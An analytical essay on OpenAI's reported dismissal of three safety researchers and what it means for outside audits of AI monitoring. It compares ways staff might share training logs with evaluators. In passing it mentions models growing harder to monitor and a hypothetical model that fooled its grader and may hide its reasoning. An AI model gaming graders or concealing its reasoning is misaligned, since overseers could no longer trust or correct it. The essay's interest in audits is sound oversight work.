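OpenAI could be right that Korbak, Balesni and Wang broke its rules and still need the outside auditors they called for. If the three did leak secrets, it doesn't follow that their recommendations are doubtful, nor do good recommendations show that the researchers did nothing wrong. Press coverage has made the two subjects hard to keep apart. EconoTimes, for example, reported the dismissals under a headline about a "Dispute Over Outside Audits", although OpenAI has never said that it dismissed anyone for wanting audits.

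The two subjects are still connected because auditors need staff to give them sensitive material, which is close to what Korbak says he was fired for. The dismissals could also make other staff less helpful to auditors, even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing the researchers.

### If the allegation is true

The main reasons for audits would still stand even if the three did give confidential information to an outside safety organisation, as Sinkewicz reported based on the Wall Street Journal's story. OpenAI's own researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute have found that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI has admitted that its leaders missed the importance of an early warning about the July agents. Anyone can read what METR and Redwood Research found in the summer. Readers can check all of this without trusting Korbak, so his conduct is no reason to doubt it.

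OpenAI has also not used its misconduct allegation as a reason to reject audits. It said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three people it had just accused, and NPR reports that its public statement repeated its commitment to bringing in outside evaluators.

The researchers' conduct does matter for claims that rest on their word:

- They acted within the working norms of the time.
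- Senior people supported Balesni's work with outsiders, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang opened the executive's email by accident.
- Their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

If one of the three researchers turned out to have lied about sharing secrets, readers should trust that person's other claims less. Readers would have less reason to doubt the other two, since a lie by Balesni, for example, would be almost no evidence about Wang's requests to the IT department. Breaking a rule is also different from lying about it, and an employee who honestly misread an unclear policy is as credible a witness as before.

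A proven leak would damage the recommendation on open dialogue more than the one on auditors. Korbak and colleagues want staff to keep using "high-bandwidth channels" with outside safety groups, which depend on staff to judge what they may share. The three fired researchers are now the best-known staff to have made that judgement. If their judgement was badly wrong, OpenAI would have a reason to supervise the channels more closely.

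If true, the allegation would also be evidence for critics' existing worry that giving outsiders access leads to leaks. But it would be only one case, in which an insider broke the rules. Keeping auditors out would do little to stop an employee willing to send secrets to someone outside, and better controls on what staff send would do more.

The researchers could be right about audits and still have committed the alleged misconduct. People who think outside scrutiny is urgent may be more tempted to bypass a slow approval process, and a company that dislikes scrutiny has more reason to get rid of them. Their views therefore make both misconduct and unfair dismissal somewhat more likely than for an employee with no interest in the subject.

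OpenAI's accusation, if true, would barely weaken the case for audits, while the researchers' accusation, if true, would make it much stronger. Supporters of audits therefore have little reason to worry about a full account of the dismissals.

### Is the disputed conduct what an audit requires?

Korbak's case comes closest to linking the allegation to the call for audits. He was METR's technical contact, so passing information to METR was part of an outside investigation that OpenAI had asked for. If OpenAI objected to that work in general, it objected to something audits require. But it may have objected only to a particular file or message, in which case it may not oppose audits at all. Korbak says the company never told him which it was.

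Balesni's main outside work, by contrast, was trying to get several AI companies to agree to protect monitorability. That may be valuable, but it isn't an audit, because nobody was checking OpenAI's claims against evidence. OpenAI could have stopped all such work and still welcomed auditors. But Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so some of his conversations with outsiders may have been part of that.

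Wang's case doesn't fit the pattern. By her account, OpenAI dismissed her over an internal email, and no outside evaluator was involved. Her job had some connection with audits, since she co-led the program for safety cases, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments complement its safety cases. But that doesn't make opening the email part of an audit, so anyone who sees the dismissals as an attack on outside scrutiny has to explain hers separately.

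For Korbak and Balesni, the difference between helping an auditor and leaking may depend on who approved the transfer of information, what subject the approval covered and whether anyone kept a record. An accounts clerk who hands the ledgers to the company's auditor is doing an ordinary part of the job, but sending the same ledgers to the same person a month after the audit ends may be a serious breach.

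The approved subjects were probably hard to keep track of that summer. EconoTimes reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. For about two weeks of that period they were also investigating the July agents, and each project had its own scope. An employee talking to someone from Redwood Research could easily have discussed a subject that was in scope for one project but not the other. That would not excuse passing on the design of Astra, which neither project is known to have covered.

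OpenAI and the researchers disagree less in principle than their public statements suggest. OpenAI accepts that staff must share confidential material with evaluators, since it has signed agreements that depend on such sharing. Korbak and colleagues want "well-defined internal procedures" for working with outside experts and don't defend ignoring such procedures. They write that they never believed they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". The two sides now mainly dispute who could authorise a particular disclosure and how staff should have recorded it.

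### One training log, sent three ways

To see why the method matters, suppose an evaluator inside OpenAI wants to know whether training taught a model to hide its reasoning. She asks an engineer for the log of one training run, which lists the behaviour that earned the model rewards and the dates when staff changed the rules.

Halfway through the run, the team replaced the automated grader because the model had been fooling it. The log shows this only as a new version number. It also contains details of an unreleased model design, which the evaluator doesn't need.

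If the engineer follows informal custom, he sends her the file over the usual work chat within minutes. He also suggests she look closely at the days around the change of grader, which might save her a week. But she also receives the design details, because nobody has removed them. The chat shows what he sent and when, but not that anyone approved it. If a new manager decides that such files needed a review, the engineer can say only that everyone used to send them.

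He could instead photograph the log and send it through an app that deletes messages after a day. This is just as fast, and he may be franker, perhaps adding that his manager would rather nobody asked about the grader. Anyone who later stole either phone would probably find nothing. But the company no longer controls the material, because the evaluator could have saved a copy before the message disappeared.

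Suppose the model's design appears in a newspaper a month later. OpenAI can't show that the engineer leaked it, and he can't show that he sent only the pages about rewards. The evaluator also can't prove where her evidence came from if OpenAI disputes it.

Under rules like those Apollo accepted in November, the evaluator would take her request to an employee OpenAI had approved for such conversations. He would check that the log was within scope, remove the design details and let her read it on a company device. That could take days, but it would leave a record of the request and the approval. But the approved employee may not have worked on the run and may not think to mention the grader.

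Even if he explained the change, she could not publish his explanation unless OpenAI attested to it or independent evidence supported it. That evidence might come from comparing the model's behaviour before and after the version number changed.

| | Speed | Secrecy | Candour | Later proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal custom | Minutes | Depends on the engineer's care | High | Shows what he sent, but not who approved it |
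| Disappearing messages | Minutes | Good against thieves, poor for the company | Highest | Almost none, for either side |
| Approved contact with attestation | Probably days | Good | Limited to what the contact knows and chooses to say | Good, and OpenAI may confirm the finding |

To find and report a problem, an evaluator needs candour from staff as well as proof. OpenAI's current rules are much better at providing proof. The company could get more of both by approving subjects in advance instead of individual people. Anyone who had worked on the training run could then discuss it with the evaluator on a company system that kept the messages, and a reviewer would need to step in only for files that contained designs. An engineer who was afraid of his manager would still need a confidential way to reach the Safety and Security Committee, or an evaluator who was free to contact it for him.

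No published report shows that Korbak or Balesni sent audit evidence in disappearing messages. The reports concern chats with Ryan Greenblatt, and the content of those chats remains unknown.

### Pretext or misconduct?

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. The stated reason can still be true, because an employer that wants to get rid of a critic can wait until the critic breaks a minor rule. Proof that Balesni broke a rule would not refute his claim that the firing was "pretextual". OpenAI would also have to show that it would have dismissed an employee who had not criticized it for the same violation.

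Most of what the public knows about the dismissals does little to show whether the researchers were fired for genuine misconduct or on a pretext, because it would be about equally likely in either case.

| What is known or reported | If the dismissals were a pretext | If OpenAI was punishing real misconduct | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing | Likely, because he could rebut a specific charge | Possible, if OpenAI wanted to protect a secret or limit its legal risk | Slightly favours pretext |
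| OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR | Unlikely if the aim was to end METR's work, but possible if the aim was to remove three critics | Likely | Counts against one version of pretext |
| OpenAI now limits which staff can talk freely to evaluators | Likely | Likely, after a suspected leak | No |
| Some of the three used disappearing messages on an unapproved app | Possible, especially if many colleagues did the same | Likely | Slightly favours misconduct |
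| OpenAI dismissed other safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 | Possible | Possible | No |

OpenAI says it acted after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Such an investigation normally produces written findings, so OpenAI could presumably have given Korbak a date or a document. But employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and their lawyers often prefer them to say little. An exact charge might also have revealed how OpenAI had traced the information. By Wang's account, OpenAI was less vague with her and gave a fairly specific reason.

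OpenAI's continued work with METR is good evidence that it did not dismiss the three researchers to end that relationship. METR's proposal for another test of OpenAI's monitors, linked in OpenAI's November announcement, is dated 14 October, less than a week after the letter came out. The evidence is weaker because Korbak and colleagues had publicly warned that OpenAI might drop METR, and keeping METR was the easiest way for the company to prove them wrong.

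They had also warned that auditors might get narrower access, and Apollo complained of this in December. Narrower access could mean that OpenAI was trying to avoid scrutiny, or that it believed it had just had a leak and had become nervous about sharing its training records.

The Signal chats are harder to assess without knowing what other staff did. If dozens of OpenAI employees talked to outside researchers on Signal and kept their jobs, dismissing these three for it would look selective. If almost nobody else did, the chats would look much more like misconduct. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, so even knowing what other staff did wouldn't settle whether they were fair.

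It is also suspicious that three people who had campaigned for the same cause lost their jobs together for apparently different offences. Hindustan Times' introduction to the Journal's report says they "had been fighting to keep workings of AI systems visible". That shared cause would explain the dismissals if OpenAI wanted to silence them. But the timing also has an innocent explanation if, as Free Press Journal says, the investigation began as a search for the source of the Astra article. Staff who worked on monitorability would have been natural suspects, so any other violations it turned up would probably be theirs.

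The earlier dismissals don't help much. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, in 2024 after an internal power struggle. It calls Aschenbrenner an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, who had been involved in a failed attempt to remove Altman. People who distrust OpenAI will see a habit of accusing inconvenient safety researchers of leaking, while people who trust it will see consistent enforcement of its rules on secrets. Wang evidently takes the first view. In a post that Forlini quotes, she wrote, "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances."

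Free Press Journal also mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest suggests that OpenAI faced real security threats, but the newspaper doesn't link the engineer to the three researchers.

OpenAI now seems unlikely to have fired the researchers to get rid of outside auditors, since it went on to sign agreements with four evaluators. More plausibly, at least one of the three broke a real rule, and OpenAI responded more harshly because their campaign had become a nuisance. There is no direct evidence of that motive, but this explanation would explain why both sides seem so sure of their case, and it is consistent with both OpenAI's retention of METR and the Signal chats.

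### Could justified dismissals still discourage staff?

A fair dismissal can discourage useful conversations if the employer doesn't explain it. When a bank dismisses a cashier for stealing, honest cashiers have little reason to change how they work, because they know what the offence was and that they haven't committed it. OpenAI's staff know much less about what their three colleagues did.

OpenAI's silence has this effect even if it has good reasons for it. Its assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns helps only those who believe it. The assurance also doesn't cover an employee who has no concern to raise but answers an evaluator's question in more detail than a manager would like.

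If staff had been sending sensitive designs to outsiders without permission, OpenAI should want to discourage that. But if employees don't know exactly what is forbidden, cautious ones may also withhold information they are allowed to share with auditors. A new employee, or one whose visa depends on the job, has even more reason to be careful.

There is little evidence that this has happened. The three researchers say that their former colleagues are afraid, and they may well be right, since they still know people at OpenAI. But their warning is not a neutral report of how employees feel, because they were also trying to get those employees to act. Wang urged them to "take a stand now against this kind of maneuver". The research leader's memo is no better as evidence about ordinary staff, since frightened employees may not tell management how they feel.

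The reports on the dismissals by the Associated Press, EconoTimes and Free Press Journal quote no current employee on the subject. That is hard to interpret, because staff who were afraid to talk to METR would probably be even more afraid to talk to a reporter, and staff who felt nothing had changed would have little reason to call one.

Some evidence of pressure at OpenAI predates the October dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about those risks. In September 2026, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki. OpenAI denied this. These accounts make the researchers' warning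 more believable because they come from other people, but they also mean that any fear among staff now may partly predate the dismissals.

They also show that some employees spoke up despite the pressure. In July, hundreds of people at OpenAI signed the petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. If far fewer were willing to sign something similar today, that would be informative, though their views could also have changed.

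The effect on auditors would be greatest in unplanned conversations. In the summer, several OpenAI researchers mentioned the models' earlier message boards to METR and Redwood Research, although the agreed questions didn't cover them. A nervous employee could have used that as an excuse to say nothing. Likewise, the engineer in the training-log example could hand over the correct file and leave out his remark about the grader. He would break no rule, and the evaluator wouldn't know he had left anything out.

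The November rules may help a little, because staff with approval know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. Having to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation could further deter everyone else. OpenAI could reduce the risk by promising in writing not to punish anyone for honestly answering an evaluator's question within the agreed scope, even if the answer later turned out to include too much. The promise would especially matter to staff because California's whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures to private evaluators. OpenAI could still dismiss people who deliberately passed secrets to someone with no right to them.
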